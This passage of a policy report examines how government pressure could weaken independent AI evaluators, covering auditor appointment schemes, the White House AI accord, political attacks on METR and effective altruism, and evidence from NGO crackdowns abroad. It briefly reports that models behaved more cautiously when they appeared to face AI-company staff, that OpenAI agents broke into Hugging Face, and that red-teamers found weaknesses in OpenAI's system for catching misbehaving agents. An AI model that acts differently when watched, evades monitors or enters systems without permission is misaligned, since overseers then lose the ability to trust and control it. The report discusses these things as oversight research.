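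The deletion schedule has to be in place before an evaluator knows of an investigation or can reasonably expect one, because from then on it must stop deleting anything relevant. Destroying records to obstruct a federal investigation can carry up to 20 years in prison, a far greater danger than keeping most of the documents would pose.

Evaluators can also improve their contracts with developers. A good clause gives the developer several days' notice of any demand, where the law permits, and requires the developer, if it wants to challenge the demand, to cover the cost. It also states that obeying a court order does not breach the agreement. Some directors' and officers' insurance policies cover the cost of answering a subpoena, while others pay only after someone files a lawsuit, so evaluators need to check before buying one.

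Finally, staff should know who will receive a demand and which lawyer to call. They should not answer an investigator's questions on the spot, even informally, because a false statement to a federal agent can be a crime. From the first day, the evaluator should also use its dated record of official threats and contacts to list partners who withdraw, donors who hesitate and projects it postpones. Media Matters got into court early because its staff could swear to such losses while they were still happening.

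## Who chooses the auditor and who controls access to the models

A government that can influence whose audits count can weaken an evaluator without investigating it or interfering with its funding. If officials leave an evaluator off an approved list, it may keep its charitable status and its donors, but developers will have little reason to show it their unreleased models. The evaluator would also struggle to challenge the decision in court, because the government would not have taken away anything it already had.

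In the United States, AI companies still choose their own outside auditors. The six companies that signed the White House accord have each promised to hire one by the end of 2026. One of the officials overseeing that promise has publicly attacked effective altruism, a movement that has helped fund AI safety research.

### Appointment by the company

In most evaluations so far, the developer has invited the evaluator and set the terms of access, which it can decline to renew. In an essay of 12 September 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, proposed a stronger version of this arrangement. Outside evaluators would work inside AI companies, with a right to publish and access comparable to that of the companies' own risk teams. Anthropic could still redact sensitive or proprietary material, but it could not remove a finding just for being unfavourable.

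In *Can independent AI auditors keep up with frontier AI development?*, Krywko interviews two specialists who object to the plan. Maurice Chiodo, a Cambridge mathematician who says he has audited around 30 AI companies, argues that auditors need access to staff more than to documents, because an auditor with a million documents gets no more done than one with none. But he warns that auditors who share an office and Friday drinks with employees find it hard to criticise them. Lilian Edwards, an emerita professor of law at Newcastle University, calls the plan "an absolute recipe for cultural capture". She expects companies to decide what to redact on political and commercial grounds.

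A developer that controls access may also affect how its model behaves during a test. In August 2026, Transluce reported that models behaved differently depending on who they appeared to be talking to, even when the task stayed the same. Their answers tended to be more cautious when the user appeared to work for an AI company. The effects were small on average, but an evaluator using an account that the model could recognise might see better behaviour than the public does.

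Governments have no formal role in appointing auditors, but AI companies need a great deal from governments. In 2026, the Defense Department designated Anthropic a supply chain risk, a label that can shut a company out of defence work. A federal judge later struck down the designation, according to CSIS's *METR Investigates OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident and California Legislature Advances IVO Framework*. A company in that position might drop an auditor that officials disliked without being asked. The *Vullo* ruling would help the auditor only if the auditor could show that officials had threatened the company.

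### Appointment by a licensing body

Under a licensing system, the state approves several private auditors and each developer picks one. In 2026, California's legislature passed a bill of this kind, SB 813, whose supporters call the approved auditors independent verification organisations. As introduced in 2025, the bill let the state's attorney general approve auditors for renewable three-year terms and revoke that approval. A developer certified by one of these auditors would have gained a defence against some lawsuits.

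Legislators changed the bill before passing it, but the original version illustrates the main risk. Attorneys general are usually elected politicians, and those of Texas and New Jersey have both investigated nonprofits whose views they opposed. An official with the power to license auditors could exclude one by letting its term run out. Developers could also avoid a strict auditor by choosing a more lenient one from the list.

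The US Congress created the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board in 2002 to register and inspect the firms that audit listed companies. The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) appoints the board's members and can remove them. In 2021, under a Democratic chair, the SEC removed the board's chairman. In 2025, the SEC's Republican chairman asked the board's next chair, Erica Williams, to resign, and she did. Both changes let a new administration reshape the body that oversees these audit firms, though neither targeted a particular firm.

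A licence gives its holder some protection, because American officials generally have to offer notice and a hearing before they revoke a professional licence. A first-time applicant usually has a weaker claim to either. Evaluators that obtain a licence under a friendly government would therefore be safer under a later hostile one than those that wait.

### Appointment by a regulator

In the European Union, both companies and a regulator can appoint evaluators. The EU's AI Act of 2024 requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to evaluate them and reduce serious risks. A voluntary code of practice, published in July 2025, sets out how to comply, though Meta refused to sign it. Companies that sign the code's safety chapter agree to use qualified independent external evaluators. They do not need one if a new model is no riskier than one already shown to be acceptable, or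 if they cannot find a qualified evaluator after a proper search, such as a public call open for 20 working days.

The European Commission can also evaluate a model through its AI Office or appoint outside experts to do so. It can order an evaluation to check compliance when the developer's documents are insufficient, or to investigate a serious risk. The experts must be independent of AI developers, and the developer cannot veto them. If the developer refuses access, the Commission can fine it up to 3 per cent of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The Commission has been able to enforce these rules since August 2026.

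The Commission decides which experts to appoint, and no evaluator has a right to be chosen, so a future Commission could pass over one it disliked. That evaluator could still work for developers under the code, so it would not depend on a single institution. An American evaluator that the US government disliked could also seek work from the EU. METR, for example, provides technical assistance to the AI Office.

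### Appointment by statute

A legislature can require audits and say who is qualified to carry them out, or it can name the auditor in the law. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, does neither. Large developers must publish how they use third parties to assess catastrophic risks, but the law does not require an audit, and developers choose the third parties themselves. Even so, *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi 2026), a Carnegie Endowment report, describes SB 53 as a way for government to verify what companies claim, and notes that it has inspired similar frameworks in New York and Illinois. The report concludes that California will need to strengthen its evaluation ecosystem.

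Congress gave the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) the job of investigating air accidents in the United States by law, so an airline cannot hire a different investigator after a crash. METR's inquiry into the OpenAI and Hugging Face breach had no such legal basis. A commenter on the LessWrong copy of *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior* blamed OpenAI for its "extremely restrictive terms". The commenter wanted neutral investigators to have "NTSB-level access", required by law if companies would not grant it.

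Only the legislature can take away a role that a statute assigns, but a president can still try to remove the people who fill it. Congress allowed the president to remove NTSB members only for inefficiency, neglect of duty or malfeasance. President Trump nonetheless dismissed the board's vice-chair, Alvin Brown, in May 2025.

| Who appoints | Example | Who can block or remove the auditor | Easiest way for a hostile government to interfere |
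|---|---|---|---|
| The company | METR at Anthropic | the company, by ending access | let the company know which evaluators it dislikes |
| A licensing body | California's SB 813, as introduced | the licensing official; a developer can also pick a rival | delay a licence, or replace the body's leaders |
| A regulator | the European Commission's own evaluations | the regulator, but not the developer | appoint other experts |
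| A statute | the NTSB for air accidents | the legislature | dismiss the auditor's leaders or cut its budget |

Developers have the most control when they appoint the auditor, and governments have the most under the other three arrangements. An evaluator is safest where it can qualify by more than one route, as in the EU.

### What the White House accord requires

The White House accord lets each company choose its auditor. The chief executives or other leaders of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia and xAI (now part of SpaceX) signed it with President Trump on 29 September 2026. Microsoft and Amazon did not sign. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes the accord's four layers.

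1. The company runs internal controls that monitor what its models can do and whether they behave as intended, and that keep them from hacking or otherwise entering systems.
2. An internal team checks that the controls work and that staff fix any problems.
3. An "independent external auditor or evaluator" assesses whether the controls are working.
4. An independent committee of the company's board receives reports from the internal teams and the external auditor, and makes sure that the company deals with what they find.

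The accord creates no new legal duties, though it mentions that laws or regulations might eventually follow. Its supporters disagree about how much it achieved. Basu (2026) reports in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* that Amodei called it only "a start", while Trump's adviser David Sacks presented it as proof that the companies were "accepting responsibility".

The companies met the administration's AI task force on 3 December, and the White House then published the first dates. *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'* (Stan, 2026) lists five commitments.

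| What each company promised | Due by |
|---|---|
| set up its own team to watch over model safety | end of December 2026 |
| engage an outside auditor | end of December 2026 |
| publish a plan and timetable for technical safety controls | end of December 2026 |
| settle the minimum standards that those controls must meet | end of January 2027 |
| try to convene independent board members to check that it is keeping to the accord | end of January 2027 |

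Each company must hire an auditor a month before the deadline for settling the standards that the auditor would check. The first board meeting is due on the same day as the standards, and there is no deadline for finishing an audit, so the committee may have no external findings to review.

### What the accord leaves open

The accord's biggest gap is that it does not define who may carry out an assessment, what makes an assessor independent or how to handle conflicts of interest, as Desai points out in *The giant loophole in the White House AI deal* (2026). Two companies could therefore meet the same commitment with assessments of very different quality, and one might hire the firm that helped design the controls under review. Desai runs Schellman, which sells accredited AI assurance and would benefit from stricter rules. The commercial auditor who wrote Federal News Network's *I audit tech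 companies for a living* (2026) would also benefit, and makes a similar argument on the ground that careful auditors need protection from careless competitors. Both have a commercial interest, but their reading of the accord is correct.

The scope is also unclear. In September, the companies promised an "auditor or evaluator" who would assess their controls. The December statement, as quoted in The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*, mentions only an "auditor", who would "monitor model safety". An accounting firm could check whether a company follows its own procedures, but testing whether a model can evade those procedures takes the kind of technical work that METR and Apollo do. Desai argues that good assurance needs both. If companies read "auditor" narrowly, they could satisfy the accord without giving a technical evaluator access to their models.

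The auditor reports to the board committee, and none of the four layers requires the company to publish the findings. An auditor that found a serious weakness might not be able to tell the public unless its contract allowed it to publish.

Companies face no penalty for missing a deadline or ignoring a finding. Duball reports in *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments* that Trump called the accord "morally binding", but that nobody announced any means of enforcing it. No layer stops a company from dismissing an auditor whose conclusions it dislikes.

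Whoever fills these gaps will gain influence over evaluators. The signatories agreed to meet regularly to set standards and best practices. If those standards came to define a qualified auditor, six companies would in effect decide who could audit them. Professional bodies are already writing their own rules. Desai describes a joint product from a body called AIUC and the AICPA (the American accountants' association) that combines an established type of security audit with a certificate for AI agents and quarterly retesting. Accounting firms could probably meet such requirements more easily than research charities. A rule that accepted only accredited firms could shut out most nonprofit evaluators without any political motive, or while concealing one.

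The administration's task force could also influence which auditors companies hire. Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, chairs it. Its vice-chairs include Emil Michael, a senior Defense Department official who has attacked effective altruism, and Andrew Ferguson, who led the Federal Trade Commission when it demanded records from Media Matters. There is no public evidence that either has told a company whom to hire.

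### Which auditors the companies have named

No appointment made specifically under the accord was publicly known by early December. Some signatories already worked with outside evaluators. Anthropic has METR staff inside the company and has named Accenture as another evaluator, and OpenAI has an agreement with Apollo.

One recent project closely matches the accord's third layer. In October, METR reported that one of its employees and one from Redwood had spent three weeks trying to defeat OpenAI's internal system for catching misbehaving agents and found several new weaknesses. METR had done a similar test at Anthropic in March. It also assessed agents at Google and Meta in early 2026, in an exercise that did not include Nvidia or SpaceX.

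It is uncertain whether any of this work will count towards the December deadline. If a company announces that it has replaced a technical evaluator with a general auditing firm, that would be the first clear sign of how that company interprets the accord.

### The campaign against effective altruism

Effective altruism is a movement that uses evidence and reasoning to work out how to do the most good with limited time or money. Many of its members think advanced AI could cause a global catastrophe. Coefficient Giving, a major funder of AI evaluators, has links to the movement.

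The attacks on effective altruism began soon after leading AI companies called for slower development. Amodei published his essay on Saturday 12 September 2026, and Sam Altman of OpenAI, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Elon Musk also called for a slowdown. Two days later, Trump told Nvidia's chief executive that fear of AI taking over was "a hoax". Scribner (2026), in *This obscure philosophy has become Trump's new AI bogeyman*, reported that the Defense Department posted the slogan "Americanism, not effective altruism" in the same few days. Michael told Fox News that the push for AI safety came from a "pretty dystopian" ideology. Sacks said organisations linked to the movement belonged to a "Doomer Industrial Complex" that wanted stricter regulation.

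The administration mainly argued that this view of AI would make the United States fall behind China. Gold (2026) reports in *Behind the Trump administration's pro-AI meme campaign* that by 17 September the administration was casting effective altruists as the enemy in an organised online campaign.

The following week, a memo began to circulate inside the White House. It claimed that effective altruism had "built the AI-doom pipeline" and put "shrimp over families", a reference to some members' concern for animal welfare. A political adviser to Trump who did not work for the White House wrote it, according to *Trump allies open new front against Anthropic CEO over AI "doomerism"* (Curi and Caputo, 2026). The memo mainly attacked Amodei, who says he is not a member of the movement. It also dwelt on his family ties to Coefficient Giving, a philanthropy that funded AI safety and that his brother-in-law,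 Holden Karnofsky, used to lead.

The memo came from an outside adviser and was not government policy, but it gave officials a reason to distrust any group with money from Coefficient, whatever the quality of its tests. Curi and Caputo also found critics of the movement among Democrats and technology investors.

### The criticism of METR's personal ties

METR's turn came in the same week as the first attacks. By the end of August, it had published its *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), on how OpenAI's agents had broken into Hugging Face. Two METR employees and a Redwood researcher on contract to METR spent a total of six days at OpenAI. METR wrote that OpenAI's redactions removed nothing important to its conclusions, except where it noted otherwise.

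On 18 September, Curi reported that critics had singled out people at METR for their links to effective altruism and to the companies they examined. One of the investigation's leaders was married to Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher and former government official who had just joined the board of OpenAI's nonprofit foundation. An Anthropic employee had also recently moved to METR. Some White House officials and AI executives thought existing evaluators in general were too close to the leading AI companies.

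METR replied that it takes no money from those companies and that Christiano had joined OpenAI's board after the investigation ended. The timing is a good answer to the charge that the investigator was judging a spouse's organisation. However, it does not show when Christiano and OpenAI began discussing the appointment, and it would not cover any later investigation of OpenAI by the same person. METR's policy is to reduce conflicts of interest where it can and disclose the rest in its reports. Christiano also had an earlier connection to METR, having founded the research centre where it began.

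AI companies and safety officials offered the broader defence that the field has always been small and that former employees of AI companies are well suited to testing models. For example, by the time the Carnegie Endowment's report on SB 53 came out, some of its writers and advisers had moved to Anthropic, OpenAI, Coefficient Giving and the California office that receives incident reports under the law. A rule that excluded everyone with such ties would leave few people able to do the work, so stricter disclosure and recusal rules would be more practical.

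METR can address the complaint about personal ties by keeping the employee off the case, as any serious auditor should, but it can't address the complaint about its staff's beliefs about AI that way. An official who excluded an evaluator because of a spouse's job would be applying an ordinary conflict-of-interest rule, while one who excluded it because its staff were effective altruists would be acting on their views. When critics raise both complaints at once, it is hard to tell which one led to a decision.

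### The alternatives to METR

The alternatives that people proposed in September have conflicts of their own. Curi described three.

One was the defence contractor Booz Allen, whose head of AI, Eric Syphard, argued that many existing tests measure performance and neglect problems such as how often a model writes software with security holes. That is a fair criticism of commercial benchmarks, which grew partly out of marketing, but it applies much less to METR's work on loss of control. A company that relies on government contracts would also find it harder than a charity to publish something the government disliked.

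Musk suggested that American and Chinese AI companies review each other's models. The companies have the expertise, but a competitor could exaggerate a rival's faults, or overlook them in return for the same favour. They would also have to show each other their most valuable secrets.

A former Trump adviser proposed John Carmack, a well-known programmer, as the auditor. Carmack founded an AI company in 2022, so he would be judging competitors. One person also could not test the models of six large companies.

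The White House did not choose among these ideas. An official told Curi that the companies needed to agree on what they wanted. Eleven days later, the accord left each company to hire its own auditor.

METR kept its access through the autumn. Its president, Chris Painter, submitted testimony to the Senate on 30 September, and its staff moved into Anthropic in October. The campaign had therefore not driven METR out of the leading companies by early December, although it may have made companies that had never worked with METR warier of doing so.

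### Changes at the government's own testing centre

The Commerce Department's AI testing centre could be a check on company-appointed auditors. The administration has renamed it the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI). It evaluates the safety and capabilities of advanced models and takes part in the administration's voluntary framework for testing them before release. But it has itself become less independent during 2026.

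*Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026), an Associated Press investigation published by ABC News, reports that CAISSI's new director lost the job in April, within days of being hired. The replacement resigned after a few months, and the head of CAISSI's parent institute has since also served as CAISSI's acting director. The investigation also found that CAISSI had stopped publishing its reports on how safely AI systems performed. In August, members of Congress began asking why the reports had stopped.

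CAISSI's budget is $10 million a year, about an eighth of its British counterpart's and half of what the example evaluator spends. METR raised about $71 million in commitments in six months, though donors may pay them over several years. CAISSI therefore depends heavily on whichever officials can find it more money.

The White House has gradually taken a larger role in running CAISSI. In October, Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026) relayed a report that six months earlier Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick had invited two White House officials to help manage CAISSI: Michael Kratsios, who directs science and technology policy, and Sean Cairncross, the national cyber director. The administration now planned to move three senior CAISSI staff to the White House, where they would report to both men. In November, two former officials told the Associated Press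 that CAISSI staff had recently been asked to report informally to a White House office. Both accounts relied on unnamed sources, but they broadly agree.

A White House official blamed the change on poor coordination with the Commerce Department and said CAISSI's leaders needed to be closer to the people who decide AI policy. This reason is plausible, because even an independent testing centre does little good if officials ignore it. Some observers also think closeness to the president could bring the centre more prominence and money.

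The officials who want American companies to move fast would also supervise the staff who might advise slowing down. An informal reporting line makes this problem worse because it leaves no clear record of who asked for what.

Critics fear that officials could alter CAISSI's findings or keep them quiet to please the AI industry. No public evidence shows that anyone has altered a finding, but CAISSI no longer publishes its reports, so outsiders cannot check whether anyone has changed what the staff wrote. The White House did not answer the Associated Press's specific questions about the centre. It is not publicly known who decided to stop publishing the reports, why, or what the unpublished reports contained.

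### Official access behind closed doors

The administration's own access to models is also largely secret. An executive order of 2 June 2026 set up a voluntary framework under which companies give the government early access to their most advanced systems. On 9 September, a coalition of advocacy groups asked Trump to publish the framework and have the government develop it openly (ARI, *Coalition Letter re Public Release of WH AI Framework*, 2026).

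Tech Policy Press' *Transparency and Accountability Gaps in Trump's New AI Executive Order* compares the June order's process with drug approval and vehicle safety, where agencies publish their criteria and leave records that courts or journalists can later review. Under the order, an intelligence agency would make most of the important judgments in secret. The article argues that this secrecy also makes it easier for the administration to act against particular companies.

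Officials can also cite secrecy to exclude outside evaluators. If an official review used classified information, evaluators would need security clearances to take part, and the government decides who gets one. American courts rarely reconsider a decision to refuse one. An official could therefore keep out an unwelcome evaluator without commenting on its work.

An independent evaluator can still publish its own findings about a model that the government has reviewed. But if the evaluator and the government disagreed, readers could examine only the evaluator's evidence, while the developer could point to the government's approval.

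### What exclusion would cost the example evaluator

If AI companies hired only auditors from an approved list and the example evaluator was not on it, the evaluator could lose the $2 million a year it earns from commercial clients. This direct loss would be modest, since the evaluator's reserves would cover it for four years.

Losing access to models could cost the evaluator much more. Suppose that half of its foundation money, $6.5 million a year, pays for research that requires access to unreleased models. Without that access, the evaluator would have to change or abandon the research, and the foundations might give the money to an evaluator that was on the list. The total gap would then be $8.5 million a year, and its reserves would last about 11 months. This is a greater danger than losing all its federal contracts, and the evaluator might have no decision to appeal.

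An access agreement could at least make an exclusion visible. Under a silent-withdrawal term like the one in METR's four-company exercise, a company could drop an evaluator at an official's private request, and the public would never know that the company had taken part. A safer agreement would run for a fixed period, require the company to give the evaluator written reasons for ending access early, and let the evaluator announce that its access had ended. The company could still end access, but it might also have to explain the decision to its customers.

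## What pressure does to monitoring groups: survival, output and self-censorship

Government pressure is more likely to make an organisation cut staff, drop a sensitive subject or word its reports more cautiously than to close it at once, which rarely happens. Readers may never notice these changes. Most research on them concerns human rights groups in poorer countries. Election monitors and pollsters in Russia and private economists in Argentina are more similar to AI evaluators, because they published measurements that their governments disliked. After officials acted against them, outsiders could still get some of the figures. An AI evaluator's findings would be harder to replace, since nobody can test an unreleased model without the developer's consent.

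### Where foreign-funding laws spread

*Hands Off My Regime!* (Dupuy, Ron and Prakash, 2016) examines 153 low- and middle-income countries between 1993 and 2012. Thirty-nine of them, about a quarter, adopted laws restricting foreign aid to local nongovernmental organisations (NGOs). The study uses event history analysis to estimate how likely a country without such a law is to adopt one at a given time.

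When foreign aid rose by one logarithmic unit (to about 2.7 times as much), the probability that a government adopted a restrictive law rose by 6.7 per cent. The combination of aid and competitive elections raised it by 11 per cent. The researchers attribute this to governments that have just won a contested election seeing foreign-funded groups as support for their opponents. These results cover only when governments pass such laws, so the laws' effects on the groups need separate evidence.

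### Which groups survived in Ethiopia

The best-documented effects come from Ethiopia, whose 2009 law kept groups with more than 10 per cent foreign income out of human rights work. Ron (2025), in *A Human Rights Funding Tragedy Foretold*, reports that the number of registered NGOs fell from 3,800 to 2,059 by 2011. Of 125 human rights groups, 12 or 13 remained.

A narrower count shows a smaller decline in Ethiopia's sector as a whole. *Donor Responses to Civil Society Repression* (Heiss and Chaudhry, 2025) reports that the number of local groups fell by 25 per cent and the number of international groups only from 266 to 262. Some of the losses also did the country little harm. *Who Survived?* (Dupuy, Ron and Prakash, 2015) found that most "briefcase" NGOs, sham organisations set up to attract foreign money, disappeared along with the human rights groups.

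Many of the groups that survived changed their work, which a count of closures would miss. The Organization for Social Justice became the Organization for Social Development and moved from human rights to corporate social responsibility, according to INCLUDE, a research platform on African development. ActionAid Ethiopia removed "denial of rights" from its mission statement.

The Human Rights Council (HRCO), Ethiopia's oldest independent monitor, kept its mission but lost 80 per cent of its staff. FIDH's *Impact of the CSO Proclamation on HRCO* records that the council had to shrink or close every programme. *エチオピアにおける NGO 活動* (2016), a Japanese journal article on Ethiopian NGOs, found through interviews that surviving groups worded their reports carefully.

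Some of this damage was reversible. After Ethiopia replaced the law in 2019, ICNL asked 11 organisations about their recovery, and ten said restored foreign funding was a key reason. The sample is small and leaves out groups that never recovered. The reform left officials with other powers. In December 2024, the regulator suspended the same Human Rights Council and another rights group, accusing them of lacking independence and exceeding their mandate, according to Human Rights Watch's *Ethiopia* (2025).

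### Whether restrictions reduce criticism

A group can survive and still publish less. Amnesty International's Urgent Actions, public appeals about specific human rights violations, are a rough measure of this because Amnesty relies on local groups for the details. A statistical study of 159 countries from 1998 to 2007 compared the number of appeals with how many of eleven types of restriction each government used, ranging from travel limits and funding bans to arrests and killings. It controlled for other influences, including state violence, armed conflict, protests and national income.

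Appeals increased as governments added up to six types of restrictions, then decreased as they added more. Moving from no restrictions to six was associated with at least 2.8 more appeals a year, and moving from six to ten with at least 1.5 fewer. The average was 1.9 appeals per country each year. When Reuters news reports replaced appeals as the measure of criticism, the increase was no longer statistically significant, but the decrease remained.

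The early increase probably came from Amnesty defending its local partners, since neither protests nor the number of local human rights groups grew. Public criticism of a government can therefore rise while the supply of new facts shrinks. An evaluator under pressure might likewise attract more supportive commentary while having less to report.

The Egyptian Organization for Human Rights reported less on grave abuses under government pressure. In 1999 it issued 17 press statements, nine of them on grave abuses. By then Egypt had detained its secretary general, frozen its assets and begun to require permission for foreign funding. In 2000 it issued six statements, and none concerned abuses as severe as torture. The organisation had to cut staff and close provincial offices. Amnesty kept warning that Egyptian prisoners might face torture, but it rarely had testimony from victims.

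Few democracies come near the turning point. In 107 of the countries, governments never used more than five types of restriction. This evidence suggests that allies of an American evaluator facing an audit and a hostile press campaign would speak up, but it offers little insight into what the evaluator itself would publish.

### Laws, enforcement and later repression

Chaudhry and Heiss (2021), in *NGO Repression as a Predictor of Worsening Human Rights Abuses*, asked whether pressure on NGOs gives early warning of wider abuses. They recorded ten kinds of legal barrier in almost every country from 1990 to 2013, along with expert ratings of how governments treated civil society in practice. Each extra barrier predicted a human rights score about 5 per cent lower the following year. A one-point worsening in the treatment rating predicted a fall of almost a quarter in a typical country, from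 0.22 to 0.17.

Those percentages look more precise than they are, because the human rights scale runs from roughly minus 3 to 5 and its zero point is arbitrary. Chaudhry and Heiss also ran a more informative forecasting test, in which they built models on data up to 2010 and used them to predict each country's level of political terror from 2011 to 2013. Without any information on NGOs, the model got 376 of 485 cases right. Adding the number of legal barriers raised that to 378, and adding the actual treatment of NGOs lowered it to 374.

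Nearly all the predictive value therefore comes from a country's recent record, and knowing about a new law adds almost nothing. One reason is that governments may leave a law unused for years. Egypt passed strict NGO rules in 2002 and enforced them selectively, while the number of NGOs kept growing. In December 2011, security forces raided 17 organisations, citing failure to register under that law. For an evaluator judging its own exposure, how officials use their existing powers matters more than how many they have.

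### How donors respond

Foreign governments tend to give less aid to a country after it restricts NGOs. *Do Donors Reduce Bilateral Aid to Countries With Restrictive NGO Laws?* (Dupuy and Prakash, 2018) covers 1993 to 2012. Heiss and Chaudhry summarise its result as a 32 per cent decline in aid from individual governments and no corresponding change in aid from international bodies such as the World Bank. Those bodies mostly fund governments directly, so restrictions on NGOs disrupt their work less.

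Laws that limit advocacy appear to deter donors more than laws that complicate registration. In *Are Donors Really Responding?* (2023), Chaudhry and Heiss used data on every aid recipient from 1981 to 2012 and found that total aid fell by 30 to 40 per cent after a law against advocacy. Registration barriers instead led donors to send more of their money through local groups. In *The Effect of NGO Laws on Bilateral Aid Flows*, Right, Springman and Wibbels studied nearly 2.3 million aid projects from 2005 to 2019. They found that the donors most committed to advocacy cut their spending on it by more than 70 per cent for several years after new restrictions.

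Experiments with private donors have had mixed results. In one by Chaudhry and Heiss, people offered more to a charity when they learned that a foreign government had restricted it. In a later experiment by Chaudhry, Heiss and Marc Dotson, a crackdown by itself made people less likely to give, but evidence of financial transparency and accountability offset much of the loss. Both experiments asked individuals about hypothetical gifts, whereas the example evaluator gets its American money from foundations, whose boards and lawyers may weigh the risk differently.

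### Why cause is hard to establish

The effects of NGO restrictions are hard to isolate because governments that impose them usually take other repressive measures in the same years. They may arrest critics, censor newspapers or tilt elections, any of which could also silence a group. In 2009, for example, Ethiopia passed both its funding cap and a sweeping anti-terrorism law, which it used against journalists and opposition politicians.

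A government may also restrict groups because they have become more critical, or because it expects them to, which would make restrictions appear to increase criticism. The Amnesty comparison addressed this by using restrictions from two and three years earlier to predict current ones. That helps only if the older restrictions affect today's appeals solely through today's restrictions, but harsh treatment three years ago may have left lasting fear.

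The most convincing evidence comes from a comparison within Ethiopia, where human rights groups almost disappeared, while local groups as a whole declined far less and international groups hardly at all. General repression would probably have reduced all of them, but the losses were concentrated among the groups that the law targeted, which suggests that the law itself did much of the damage. However, officials presumably disliked those groups most and may have harassed them in other ways too.

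Self-censorship is even harder to measure, because an unwritten report leaves no record. CORRECTIV, a German investigative newsroom, describes Russian groups that refused foreign grants and cut programmes even though the ministry had never labelled them foreign agents. Comparing labelled groups with unlabelled ones would underestimate the law's effect, because these groups would be counted as unaffected.

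### Self-censorship in the United States

American evidence from 2025 consists mainly of surveys and website reviews. In February, the Communications Network, an association of nonprofit communications staff, surveyed 340 people at nonprofits and foundations. Among nonprofit staff, 63 per cent feared government retaliation or loss of funding for their advocacy, according to The Chronicle of Philanthropy's *Fearing Retaliation, Loss of Funding, Many Nonprofits Stay Quiet on Trump* (2025). The survey may overstate the fear in the rest of their organisations, because it took place within weeks of the inauguration and covered people whose job includes considering the risks of public statements.

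The National Committee for Responsive Philanthropy looked at behaviour instead, reviewing nearly 800 foundation websites. Nonprofit Quarterly's *Study Finds Widespread Self-Censorship in the Philanthropic Sector* reports that 73 per cent had stayed silent. Silence is weak evidence of fear, because many foundations never comment on national politics. Changes to existing text are stronger evidence. NEMO's *Study shows widespread self-censorship in philanthropy in the US* reports that 8.3 per cent, or about 66 foundations, removed or rewrote language on diversity. One replaced "Equity and Diversity" with "Building social capital". Together, these foundations account for a fifth of annual foundation giving, so the largest funders seem to have been the most cautious.

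Eight per cent of foundations publicly opposed the administration's policies, and 11 per cent raised resources for the communities affected. The MacArthur Foundation was among the foundations that gave more to nonprofits that had lost federal money, according to Gettysburg Connection's *America’s nonprofit sector is pushing back against an ‘authoritarian playbook’*.

The Center for Effective Philanthropy surveyed 408 nonprofit leaders and 227 foundation leaders that August and September. Its *Mounting Pressure* found that the political climate had noticeably hurt nonprofits' ability to do their work. The Chronicle of Philanthropy noted that every nonprofit in the sample had a funder that gives at least $5 million a year. That makes the results more relevant to AI evaluators than to small local charities. But "political climate" includes funding cuts and rising demand for services as well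 as fear of speaking.

The closest evidence on how pressure affects research comes from interviews. The Communications Network's *When trust is not enough* reports that nonprofits were reconsidering research reports and softening their language because they expected scrutiny. Interviews cannot show how common this is, but they are consistent with the case of the Stanford Internet Observatory, which stopped studying elections long before a court dismissed the lawsuit against its researchers.

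### Golos and Russian election results

Golos, founded in 2000, trained volunteers to observe Russian elections and published an online map of reported violations. In April 2013, it became the first organisation that a Russian court fined under the foreign-agent law, over the Norwegian prize it had turned down. The Justice Ministry suspended it two months later. A Moscow court overturned the fine in 2014, but by then the ministry had put Golos on the foreign-agent register.

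Members had meanwhile started a movement of the same name and deliberately left it unregistered, so there was no legal entity to fine or dissolve. Volunteers could still enter polling stations by other routes, for example as observers for a candidate. The movement kept publishing, even after the ministry made it the first entry on a new list of unregistered foreign agents in August 2021, a month before a parliamentary election.

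Officials then moved from measures against the organisation to prosecuting one of its leaders. In August 2023, police arrested Grigory Melkonyants, the movement's co-chair. Prosecutors accused him of organising the work of an "undesirable organisation", a European network of election monitors that Russia had banned. In May 2025, a Moscow court sentenced him to five years in prison. Golos had survived twelve years of official pressure, but it closed that July, less than two months after the sentence, saying that the verdict put everyone who took part at risk of prosecution.

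Outsiders can still estimate fraud from official data, because Russia's Central Election Commission publishes results for each polling station. Sergei Shpilkin, a physicist who studies elections, looks for stations where both turnout and support for the winner are unusually high. He used this method to estimate that about 22 million of President Putin's votes in March 2024 were anomalous.

In 2021, the commission made this work harder by scrambling the digits in its web pages so that computers could not easily copy them, and programmers responded with tools to decode them. Even with decoded data, the method can show that a national total is implausible, but it cannot be used to show a court who stuffed the ballot box at a particular school, which a volunteer in the room could sometimes do.

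### Levada and Russian opinion polls

The Levada Center's founders worked for VTsIOM, a state-owned pollster, until the government replaced its board in 2003. They then left together and started their own firm. On 5 September 2016, 13 days before a parliamentary election, Russia's Justice Ministry declared Levada a foreign agent, citing money from abroad that included payment for work for an American university. Levada had just reported falling support for the ruling party.

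Levada stopped publishing election polls for the rest of that campaign. It also withheld its polls on the 2018 presidential race because it feared that publishing them could lead to its closure. But it kept polling, and it continued to publish the president's approval rating and, after 2022, surveys on the war in Ukraine. Its self-censorship was narrow and public, so readers knew which numbers were missing.

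Quoting the published numbers has become riskier. Since January 2025, Russian courts have fined people for quoting a foreign agent without mentioning that it is labelled as one, according to EUAA's *Foreign agents*. At least eight people had received such fines by mid-April, some reportedly without warning.

Outsiders had to rely largely on pollsters closer to the government for the missing election figures. In 2019 one of them, VTsIOM, reported that only 31.7 per cent of Russians named Putin when asked which politicians they trusted. The Kremlin asked for an explanation. Within a week, VTsIOM published the results of a different question, which asked people directly whether they trusted Putin, and 72.3 per cent said they did. Both numbers may have been accurate, but the government's displeasure influenced which one the public heard about.

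Leaks filled some of the gaps. In November 2022, Meduza, a Russian news site based in Latvia, published results from a private poll for the Kremlin, which found that 55 per cent of Russians favoured peace talks with Ukraine and 25 per cent favoured continuing the war. The government evidently wanted honest polling for its own use, whatever it let the public see. New independent groups also began telephone surveys that year.

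### The Argentine inflation fines

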